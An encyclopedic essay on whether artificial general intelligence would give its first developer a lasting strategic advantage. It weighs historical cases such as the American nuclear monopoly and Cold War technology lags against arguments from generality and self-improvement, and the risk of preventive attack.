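# Whether artificial general intelligence would give a lasting advantage where earlier technologies did not

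## How technological advantages have eroded

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Companies and governments, especially in the United States and China, are competing to build it, and scholars of AI policy and international security disagree about what the winner would gain. States that led in an important military technology have usually lost the lead within years, as rivals copied it, stole it or developed countermeasures. Some writers expect AGI to break this pattern, because a system that can work on almost any problem could also help its owner stay ahead. Others expect the lead to erode as earlier ones did, because the leader would still need factories and its rivals would still have spies and nuclear weapons.

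Definitions of AGI vary, but according to the introduction to the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), most share a few elements: the system performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general scope, and with some autonomy. The definition above does not include autonomy, which such systems would need to run a laboratory or a cyberattack unattended. Superintelligence goes further than AGI and means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans across most cognitive tasks. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point sets a higher bar, reserving the word "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field. An argument that superintelligence would overwhelm all rivals therefore does not by itself show that AGI would.

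"Lead" is also ambiguous. It can mean a lead in time, which is how long after the leader a rival reaches the same level of capability, or a capability gap, which is how much more capable the leader is at a given moment. If the leader's progress speeds up, the capability gap will grow even if the rival stays exactly two years behind.

### Four channels of erosion

Erosion is the loss of a technological advantage, and it can happen in four ways.

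- Imitation: a rival sees that something can be done and works out how to do it. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, and Europeans mastered the craft only in the eighteenth century, as Nick Bostrom recounts in *Superintelligence* (2014).
- Theft: a rival takes the design, the materials or the people who understand them. China kept silk-making secret for over two thousand years, until, in a story that Bostrom warns may be too good to be true, a Japanese expedition around AD 300 seized silkworm eggs and four girls who knew the technique.
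- Countermeasures: a rival leaves the capability alone and makes it worth less. Russian and Ukrainian troops have both set out decoys that mimic the look, radar signature and heat of real equipment, so that the enemy spends ammunition on them, as the Modern War Institute essay describes.
- A different innovation: a rival competes where the leader is not ahead. In the First World War Germany could not match the British battle fleet, and sent submarines against merchant shipping instead.

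Rivals close a technological gap when they imitate or steal the leader's technology. Countermeasures and different innovations can make the lead less useful even if the gap remains. For example, the leader may still have better battleships but gain less from them.

Technological advantages erode in several overlapping ways, and it takes little to prompt imitation. Bostrom observes that merely showing an invention works can encourage others to develop it independently, and that fear of falling behind spurs them on. Secrecy does not reliably prevent this. Cryptographers in the British signals-intelligence service had the main ideas of public-key cryptography (which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key) in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. Civilian technologies often spread without anyone having to steal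 or counter them. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses electricity as its example: Edison got rich, but the balance of power between states did not change, and every developed country now has electric power.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. For the 49 months in between, only the United States had a weapon that let one aircraft destroy a city. Officials and experts regularly cite this precedent when they discuss superintelligence.

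During its nuclear monopoly, the United States had a smaller stockpile than most people at the time could know. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official figures. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, compiled by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, lists higher figures, and Scott Sigmund Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same numbers as the Council.

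| Year | American bombs, official count | American bombs, higher count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

NRDC counts at the end of each year, which may explain part of the difference, since production was rising fast. On either count, the United States had a few dozen bombs at most for the first half of the monopoly. The official totals for explosive power average about 20 kilotons a bomb in 1945 and 25 in 1948, roughly the size of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs and far smaller than the weapons of the 1950s. Even these small totals overstate the arsenal, which in early 1947 probably contained parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled.

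A little over a month after Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. By the official count, the United States did not pass 123 until 1949, the year its monopoly ended, or 466 until 1952. Producing as many bombs as the air force wanted took longer than inventing the bomb, which had taken about three years of crash effort.

Only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior military officers and a few others knew how many nuclear weapons the United States had in 1949. Even Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put the weapons under civilian control, asked in a speech that year whether the country possessed "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", as cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Stalin may well have been guessing too, which ought to have helped an American government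 that wanted to use the bomb as a threat.

The United States gained little from its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In 1946 it proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to give up the monopoly to an international agency if no great power could veto the punishment of violators, and Stalin refused. In February 1948 Communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia. That June the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin, and the Western powers flew in food and coal for most of a year. The Soviet bomb programme continued throughout, and the United States did not use its monopoly to stop it. Stalin might have gone further in Berlin if the United States had not had the bomb, though this cannot be tested. But even if the bomb deterred an invasion, it did not give the United States the power to dictate terms.

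The United States might have been able to do more with its nuclear monopoly had it been willing. Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been in a position to achieve, a decisive military advantage in these years "and for some time thereafter". Amateur commenters debated this under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One suggested that the United States could have hit Soviet cities with its first few bombs, built more while the enemy was off balance, and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, that it had a good air force and anti-aircraft defences by 1945, and that losing a few cities would more likely have sent the Red Army across the rest of Europe. Neither claim is testable. The stockpile figures support the second commenter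 for 1945 to 1947, when there were too few bombs, but the case is more open by 1949. If the United States could ever have disarmed its rival by force, it was probably late in the monopoly or after it ended.

#### What espionage contributed

The Soviet Union got its bomb through both imitation and theft. An early source was John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official involved in the wartime atomic programme. He gave Moscow a list of American atomic scientists and may have leaked a 1941 report on the prospects for a uranium bomb, according to Sarah Pruitt of History.com. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, contributed the most. The historian David Holloway told Smithsonian Magazine, for its article *George Koval*, that Fuchs passed on "really detailed information on the design of the bombs". George Koval, a Soviet agent who kept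 track of polonium at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, complemented this with information about that rare element, which was used in the initiator that starts the chain reaction. He reported how much polonium Oak Ridge made and that it went to Los Alamos.

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the Soviet project, judged in 1943 that the stolen material let his team skip many laborious phases of the work. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the project to his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, who overrode his own scientists' objections and insisted that the first Soviet device be an exact copy of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Both details come from MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on a commercial site and a weak source. They are consistent with the report, reposted in RallyPoint's *Historians find another spy in the U.S. atomic bomb project*, that the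 1949 device was nearly identical to the American one. Beria's preference makes sense, because copying a proven design was less risky than trying a better but untested one.

Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme one to two years. If that is right, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without the spies instead of four. It would still have ended, because Soviet physicists were capable of designing a bomb themselves and knew from August 1945 that one could work. Even with stolen drawings, the Soviet state had to mine uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which was the slowest part of the job.

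The estimate rests on a record that took decades to come out, so anyone judging in 1949 how much Moscow had stolen would have guessed too low. American codebreakers read some of the Soviet spies' cables in a project called Venona, but it stayed classified until 1995 and prosecutors could not use its evidence in court. For decades historians credited three spies inside the Manhattan Project with the speed of the Soviet success. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* reports that Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes then identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years.

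The United States was also slow to accept that its monopoly was over. Paper filters on American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test. According to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior American officials did not believe this clear evidence, or did not want to, until intelligence staff showed them corroborating material.

### How long other leads lasted

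Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both treated as strategically important, for military reasons or prestige, and estimated how far the second state lagged behind the first in each.

| Technology | First state | Second state | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
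| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, deployed | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Several independently aimed warheads on one missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. The average is a little over two years, but three of the six lags are four months or less and the other three are three years or more. In the short ones, both states were already far along on similar rockets.

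Bostrom says the length of a gap is often somewhat arbitrary because it depends on what one counts as an equivalent capability. For example, the 36-month lag for the hydrogen bomb runs to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew most of its power from fusion. The lag drops to about nine months if one counts the device it tested in August 1953, which involved some fusion reactions.

The lag between the first developer of a technology and its imitators has also shrunk, from millennia for silk and porcelain to months or years during the Cold War. Bostrom thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten lags further without eliminating them. Some projects will have better staff or happen on better ideas, and a rival that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

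### Limits of the pattern

The six cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. All of them are contests between the same two states over a single generation. Four of the six technologies depend on large rockets and the other two are nuclear explosives, so a country that had caught up in one was well placed to catch up in the next. Both states were also industrial powers with first-rate physicists and governments willing to spend almost any amount. The table therefore supports a claim about rivals of that kind, but it provides little evidence about a rival that lacks the industry, money or expertise.

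Lists of technology races are also subject to selection bias, because they tend to include technologies that a rival eventually acquired. Measuring erosion by when a second state acquires a technology also understates how long the leader keeps its advantage over other states. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so the American lead over China lasted about nineteen years, and the United States still has that lead over most states.

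Some technological gaps lasted long enough to be decisive. Wheeled vehicles were in use across Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC but reached the Americas only after Columbus. In the sixteenth century, Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, although, as commenters in the KatjaGrace discussion point out, epidemics and large numbers of local allies were much of the reason they succeeded. In the late nineteenth century, European industrial states conquered most of Africa, and African societies did not catch up in time to prevent it.

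Bostrom offers a mechanism for such cases. Imitation normally favours the follower, who does not have to find out what works, much as a cyclist saves effort by riding in another's slipstream. But a follower who is too far behind, like a cyclist who has dropped out of the slipstream, may lose this benefit, because the leader's advances rest on machines, materials and skills the follower lacks. On this view, erosion is strong between near-equals and weak across a wide gap, and the Cold War record is evidence only about near-equals.

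A lead can also matter a great deal before it erodes. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan within four weeks of its first test, and Japan surrendered days later. Four years of monopoly over the Soviet Union brought nothing comparable. The Soviet Union tested its first device 49 months after the United States did, but the American lead in number of weapons grew for some years afterwards. The official US stockpile went from 170 bombs in 1949 to 1,169 in 1953.

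In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers a future that resembles the industrial revolution but runs ten to a hundred times faster, with no sudden leap by one inventor. He still sees at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would become able to dominate the world if it chose to. That estimate is one person's judgement from a historical analogy, which is open to the objections above about picking cases. But his claim concerns what the leader could do before rivals caught up, so a list of how quickly past rivals caught up cannot refute it.

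## The claim that AGI would be an exception

Kokotajlo's estimate concerns what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". This is a demanding standard, because the holder must be able to overcome every other state, including the nuclear powers. Even the United States may never have met this standard when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so a state might have a decisive strategic advantage for years and never use it.

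In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that an AGI "race" makes little sense without a finishing line, which they take to be a decisive strategic advantage. They point out that there is no GDP race because no level of GDP counts as winning. If AGI gave nobody such an advantage, losing would be much less frightening, since the winner could not dominate the losers, who might catch up in time.

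### From months of lead to a capability gap

A lead in months can be converted into a ratio of capabilities. If the leader's capability doubles every D months and the rival follows the same path L months later, the leader is L/D doublings ahead, a factor of 2^(L/D). A four-month lead therefore produces a much larger gap when capability doubles quickly than when it doubles slowly.

| Doubling time (D) | Doublings in four months (L/D) | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's |
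|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.57 | about 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 |

The seven-month figure comes from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's finding that the length of the tasks these systems can complete on their own doubled about that often. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at a little over four months, using a stricter standard of success. Nobody has observed a one-month doubling time, which is used here to illustrate what a software intelligence explosion might bring. At a seven-month pace, a leader would need to be 28 months ahead to have the same sixteenfold gap.

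Exponential growth does not by itself widen the ratio between the leader and a rival, although people often assume it does. If D and L both stay the same, so does 2^(L/D). The ratio grows only if the doublings come faster or the rival falls further behind in time. Amadori and colleagues describe a belief that once AI systems do the work of AI research, progress will compound exponentially and any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. Both conditions for a growing ratio could be met, but someone who expects the gap to widen has to argue for at least one of them.

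A large gap may also be brief. If capability doubles every month for four months and then stops improving, perhaps because the available chips can do no more, the leader finishes sixteen times ahead of a rival who is four months behind. If nobody interferes, the rival catches up in another four months.

Even a sixteenfold lead is not in itself a military advantage. METR measures the time a skilled person would need for a task, and a system that can manage a sixteen-hour task instead of a one-hour task does not make an army sixteen times as strong. Much depends on whether the lead is enough for a particular military task. A 1.5-fold lead could matter a great deal if it let the leader find hidden submarines that its rival could not, while a sixteenfold lead would make no difference there if both sides could find them or neither could. The leader also needs time to turn its AI's capabilities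 into weapons and trained units. Its rivals may not need to match it, since a state that wants only to avoid conquest can settle for being able to retaliate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether being first to build AGI would be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They define AGI strictly, as AI that equals the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and can act on its own over long periods. They suggest that progress may have no step at which AI overwhelms anyone who has only the level below, as people who favour racing seem to assume. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 yet have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. In that case, the leader would need to be ahead by a wide margin. They regard it as an open question whether anyone could get that far ahead, because rivals can steal model weights or train on the leader's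 outputs. But they allow that AI systems might find ever more efficient ways to train their successors, which could produce large leads quickly.

### The argument in four premises

Advocates rarely set the argument for an exception out in full. It can be put like this:

1. *Generality.* AGI can do most kinds of cognitive work, so a state that leads in AGI leads in weapons design, intelligence, cyber operations and industrial planning at once. Rivals have no important field left in which to get ahead instead.
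2. *Self-improvement.* AGI can do AI research, so the leader's progress speeds up and the capability gap widens faster than rivals can close it by imitation.
3. *Countermeasures.* The leader's AI finds defences against rivals' weapons, spies and saboteurs, and finds them faster than rivals can devise replies to its own weapons.
4. *Speed.* The leader can turn its capability into usable power before its rivals catch up.

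Those who think AGI would be an exception conclude that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to stop rival AI programmes, after which its lead would no longer shrink.

The self-improvement argument requires the gap to widen. The generality argument requires it to extend to whatever rivals might turn to, as Germany turned to submarines. The speed premise requires the gap to last longer than the conversion time, and the countermeasures premise requires it to keep its value in the meantime. Lock-in also requires the leader to be able to prevent other states from ever rebuilding. In the view Amadori and colleagues describe, the winner would do this by threatening or attacking other programmes. A leader could therefore be far ahead for a year, benefit enormously, and still fail to make its position permanent.

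Generality and self-improvement are logically independent. A system that was good only at AI research could improve itself without being general, and a fully general system might improve slowly for lack of chips or ideas. The premise about countermeasures depends on both. AI can defend against missiles, hackers and spies only if it is competent in all those fields, and it will outdo the rivals' own AI only if it is well ahead of it. Speed is a separate matter, since it depends on factories and testing as well as on thinking.

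The premises can partly substitute for one another. If the gap widened indefinitely, the leader would have plenty of time to build weapons. If the leader could convert a new capability into force within weeks, a lead of a few months might be enough even if it never widened. This makes it hard to estimate the probability that the whole argument is right. The premises are also not independent, because a fast software intelligence explosion would make several of them more likely. Even if each of the four had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would therefore not be the one in sixteen that independence would imply.

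Advocates also assume that the leader controls its own AI, though they tend not to list this assumption. Amadori and colleagues call it central to the view. They contrast it with the expectation that people will lose control of superintelligence, in which case the state that built it would have no advantage.

### Where the claim comes from

The oldest part of the argument is self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument does not consider rival states, so it does not address whether one would gain a lead over the others.

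In 2014, Bostrom added competition between projects to the argument. He compared the usual lag between competitors with the time AI would take to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. If this transition took days or weeks, two projects would be unlikely to go through it at the same time, and the first might finish before the second began. If it took decades, several projects would probably be under way at once. His table of Cold War lags matters here because a lag of a few months would outlast a one-week transition but cover only a small part of a ten-year one.

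In 2025 the claim entered discussions of American defence policy in a milder and a stronger form. Mitre (2025) presented the milder form to a United States Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drawing on a paper he had written with Joel Predd, his colleague at the research organisation RAND. He said AGI might lead to the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defences that a first cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to launch one in return. This falls well short of Bostrom's standard, since a country that could no longer strike back through computer networks might still have its missiles and submarines. In discussing his second problem, however, Mitre said the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than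 achieving the breakthrough first.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a stronger form of the claim. They suggested that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overwhelm the others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They expected rivals to sabotage a project that came close to building it. The Aztec comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Spaniards also relied heavily on epidemics and local allies, and it concerns superintelligence rather than AGI.

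AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* puts less weight on any particular superweapon than on the leader's ability to develop and field new breakthroughs faster than others. This argument is harder to dismiss, because refuting it takes more than showing that one imagined weapon would fail. It is also harder to check, because nobody can test a weapon that has not been described, or cite it as evidence. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, nobody can predict exactly what a wonder weapon would look like, almost by definition. The usual suggestions are a disarming cyberattack, a way to locate all of an adversary's nuclear weapons, and a system that outthinks human commanders.

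Some AI companies have made bolder claims than the scholars. In a pitch deck, Anthropic told prospective investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amadori and colleagues quote the deck from TechCrunch. Anthropic was trying to raise money, which is a reason for caution, and the later cycles have barely begun, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

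### Past technologies or the workings of AGI

People who agree about the history of the atomic bomb can still disagree about AGI, because they differ on how much past technologies can tell us about it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person in 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide on the forum LessWrong. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in AI capability.)

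Hanson favoured what psychologists call an outside view, which means predicting a case from how similar cases turned out. In his account of history, economic growth sped up at four rare transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He was therefore ready to expect another jump, but he doubted that one small project would leave the rest of the world behind. The post that opens the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky describes "UberTool", an imaginary company built around tools that help to improve one another. Hanson argued that companies already use tools to make better tools, and that these cycles have contributed to ordinary growth.

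Yudkowsky took an inside view, reasoning from how AGI would work. Human brains produced every invention on the historical lists, and they have changed very little in recorded history. An AI that could redesign itself would change the mind that does the inventing. On this view, the historical record describes innovation by minds of a fixed quality, so it may stop being a guide once the minds improve too.

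Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a fair complaint about the other's method. Hanson warned that people who dislike what an outside view implies usually explain why their own case is exceptional, as investors did during the dotcom boom. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* quotes Hanson's advice to expect "excuses why the next singularity is also an exception". Yudkowsky replied that nobody had shown which class of past cases AGI belongs to. One critic had put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have allegedly always been false, while Hanson had put it among transitions in growth, four of which happened. In the same essay, Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis".

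The estimated chance that AGI would be an exception depends heavily on which earlier technologies are counted. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has failed to happen in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). If none of the six Cold War technologies in Bostrom's table gave its inventor a decisive strategic advantage, the chance that the next technology will is one in eight. If the rockets count as one case and the nuclear explosives as another, the chance rises to one in four. If the class is a hundred military inventions of all kinds, it falls to about one in a hundred. None of these figures deserves much trust, but they show that past cases can make an exception unlikely without ruling it out, and that a small, narrow list cannot even make it very unlikely. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, another LessWrong post, sensibly recommends using several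 classes and speaking of "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

An inside view, unlike a list of cases, can help explain why a past lead eroded and whether the same cause would be present again. The American atomic bomb did not help physicists design the next bomb or help investigators catch Klaus Fuchs, who gave bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. AGI might help with both kinds of work. This shows that an exception is possible, but not that it is likely. Showing that would require measuring how quickly AI research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out and how long it takes to build what the AI designs. Reasoning about the nature of intelligence cannot replace those measurements. A plausible story with several steps can also be wrong because it leaves out a step that nobody considered.

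Historical comparison and theories of AI progress are easier to combine than the debate suggests. History is a reasonable guide to how many months a capable rival lags, and a theory of AI progress is needed to estimate how much capability grows in that time. The average lag in Bostrom's table is about 26 months. Over that time the leader would pull ahead by a factor of about 13 if capability doubled every seven months, and about 90 if it doubled every four. A lag no longer than those for earlier technologies could therefore mean a very large capability gap. Short historical lags thus leave open whether AGI would give a lasting advantage, though a large gap would not prove that the leader could dominate anyone.

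The two debaters' record slightly favours the sceptics. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their side predictions about AI, concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better", although other weightings could make them about equal or put Hanson far ahead. Those predictions concerned developments before superintelligence, so they are only indirect evidence about what would happen after it arrived.

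### Why the belief matters even if it is false

Governments will have to act before anyone knows whether AGI is an exception. Mitre told the senators that nations' beliefs about a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology.

The most direct danger is a preventive attack, in which a state uses force now because it expects to be weaker later. Zachary Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined when AGI might prompt one. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, their framework has four variables:

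- the size and character of the expected shift in power;
- how well an attack would work;
- what it would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway, including the risk that a stronger rival would make extreme demands.

Expecting a rival's advantage from AGI to last mainly makes waiting seem more dangerous. A government that thinks it is two years behind and will catch up faces two uncomfortable years, but if it thinks the gap will become permanent, it may lose its independence by waiting. Burdette and Demelash, as quoted by Clark, think an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. The pressure to attack falls if the technology spreads slowly through economies and armed forces.

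After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also thought a state more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. The second counts against the idea that the state that is behind will be the one to attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks that idea into steps, beginning with the claim that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Even if China did expect that, it would be attacking a stronger opponent that could hit back, whereas a state that already had AGI might think it could safely attack a weaker one.

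Clark concludes that the future of conflict over AI probably depends mainly on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology is as momentous as its builders think. This conclusion is stronger than the framework supports, because a convinced leader might still not attack if doing so would delay the rival by only a few months or risk nuclear war.

There is some evidence that believing AGI would give a first-mover advantage changes what officials recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the United States government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who held this belief urged a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Advice in an exercise has no real consequences, and actual officials might be more careful, but they would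 also have less time.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) respond to this uncertainty by advising the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient, instead of staking its strategy on winning. Burdette and Demelash similarly recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that a rival would gain less by attacking them. But the same protection would make it harder to stop a state that really was close to a decisive strategic advantage.

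## Generality: an advantage in many fields at once

The countermeasures that eroded earlier military leads usually dealt with one weapon or one family of weapons. Decoys draw fire away from real tanks, for example, but they do not stop an enemy from reading coded messages. A state that led in AGI might have better missiles, better codebreaking and better factories at the same time, and its rivals would need an answer to each. The argument from generality runs as follows:

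1. Past countermeasures answered one weapon at a time.
2. AGI would produce advances in many fields together.
3. A rival that blocks some of the leader's routes to victory still loses by the others.
4. So a rival cannot protect itself by collecting separate countermeasures.

Someone who accepts this argument can agree that every weapon has a counter and still expect the rival to lose. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, make a similar argument from the defender's side in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They warn that studying threats one by one could give the false impression that a series of separate fixes would protect the United States from "a tsunami of change". They do not claim that any state would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

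The second premise already has some support. Generous and colleagues compare AI's achievements in three fields with what earlier rates of progress would have suggested. In a regular contest to predict protein structures, accuracy on the hardest cases rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that pace, researchers would have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster hardware alone would not have brought until 2045. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, whereas researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. These fields bear on biological threats, weapons simulation, and materials for armour and missiles. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) adds robotics, cyber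 operations, hypersonic flight and tracking objects in space.

The three results show that one general method works in many fields. But separate specialised systems produced them, so they do not show that a single system or owner would lead in all of those fields.

Generous and colleagues also think AI changes how many ideas a state can afford to try. They roughly estimate that having six mathematicians pursue one longshot idea for breaking a code might cost a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, so even attempts far less likely to succeed could be worth making. This applies only to problems whose answers are cheap to check. They add that, as far as they knew, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

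### Ten routes to an advantage

Suppose AGI gave the leader ten independent routes to a decisive strategic advantage, and the rival could block each with probability 0.9. The rival's chance of blocking all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. The leader would therefore have about a 65% chance of succeeding by at least one route, even though each route alone would have only a 10% chance. The table gives the rival's chance of blocking every route under other assumptions.

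| Number of routes | Rival blocks each with probability 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

Nobody knows how many routes there would be. There are about three usual suggestions for a wonder weapon, and so few would leave the rival in a fairly good position. Advocates can reply that nobody has thought of most routes yet. That may be true, but then a figure of ten or fifty is a guess.

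The calculation also assumes that each route would be enough by itself to let a state dominate the world. A better weather model or stronger tank armour would be useful, but neither would be enough. Few inventions would be, and those that might would probably have to work in several steps. For example, reducing the harm from an enemy's retaliation to a tolerable level would require many demanding technical conditions to hold, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). If a route has five steps, each with an even chance of success, it works about 3% of the time. Ten such routes would give the leader about a 27% chance instead of 65%.

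Rivals can also benefit from having many independent chances. Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing American weapons would protect them from weaknesses that an enemy's AI might find. They think it safer to prepare many different ways of striking back that an enemy could not all defeat by the same means. If a state had ten independent ways of retaliating, the leader would have to disable all of them, and even with a 0.9 probability of disabling each, at least one would survive about 65% of the time. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that such preparations could set off a destabilising arms race.

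### Weaknesses that the routes share

The 35% figure depends heavily on the routes being independent. If the rival blocks each of the ten routes nine times in ten, its chance of blocking them all could be anywhere from zero to 90%. The chance is 90% if the routes always succeed or fail together, and zero if exactly one route gets through each time, as might happen if the rival could defend only nine at once.

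An intermediate case may be more realistic. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival has a general countermeasure that blocks every route, and that it otherwise blocks each route independently with probability 0.8. It still blocks any given route nine times in ten (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9), but its chance of blocking all ten rises from 35% to about 55%.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how electricity changed warfare, describes one such weakness, the German electricity supply in the Second World War. Much of German industry depended on it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey later concluded that systematic attacks on the supply would have severely crippled Germany's war industry, but the Allies had lowered its priority as a target as the bombing went on. So a shared weakness helps a rival only if the rival recognises and can exploit it.

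AGI would depend on chips and electric power in every field, which is one reason rivals might sabotage data centres. Losing data centres would slow all of the leader's research at once but would not disable weapons the leader had already built, so sabotage would work best early. A credible threat of nuclear retaliation, by contrast, could deter a conquest whatever technology had made it possible.

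Some past countermeasures were also broader than the first premise suggests. In the First World War, British radio intelligence helped defeat German submarines, and British codebreakers also read the Zimmermann telegram, a German diplomatic message whose disclosure helped bring the United States into the war. In Ukraine, radio jamming works against many kinds of drone because they all depend on radio. Armies have responded by steering drones through fibre-optic cables. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, cites the cables strewn across Ukrainian fields as a reminder that adversaries would respond to AGI too.

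### Uneven abilities

The calculation assumes that the leader needs to succeed in only one field. Many military operations need several abilities together, and the weakest of them limits what the operation can achieve. In 1914 the Russian navy had 18 diesel-electric submarines, and Ding and Dafoe judge some of the classes equal to the best abroad. But the navy relied on Germany for the engines, and the war exposed that dependence. A state whose AI designed superb missiles but misjudged how an enemy would react to them might have a similar problem.

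In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect AI's abilities to advance unevenly and warn that a system short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suggested that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Payne first made this criticism in 2018, and it applies less clearly to language models, which learn from human writing and do not need to assume that everyone is rational.

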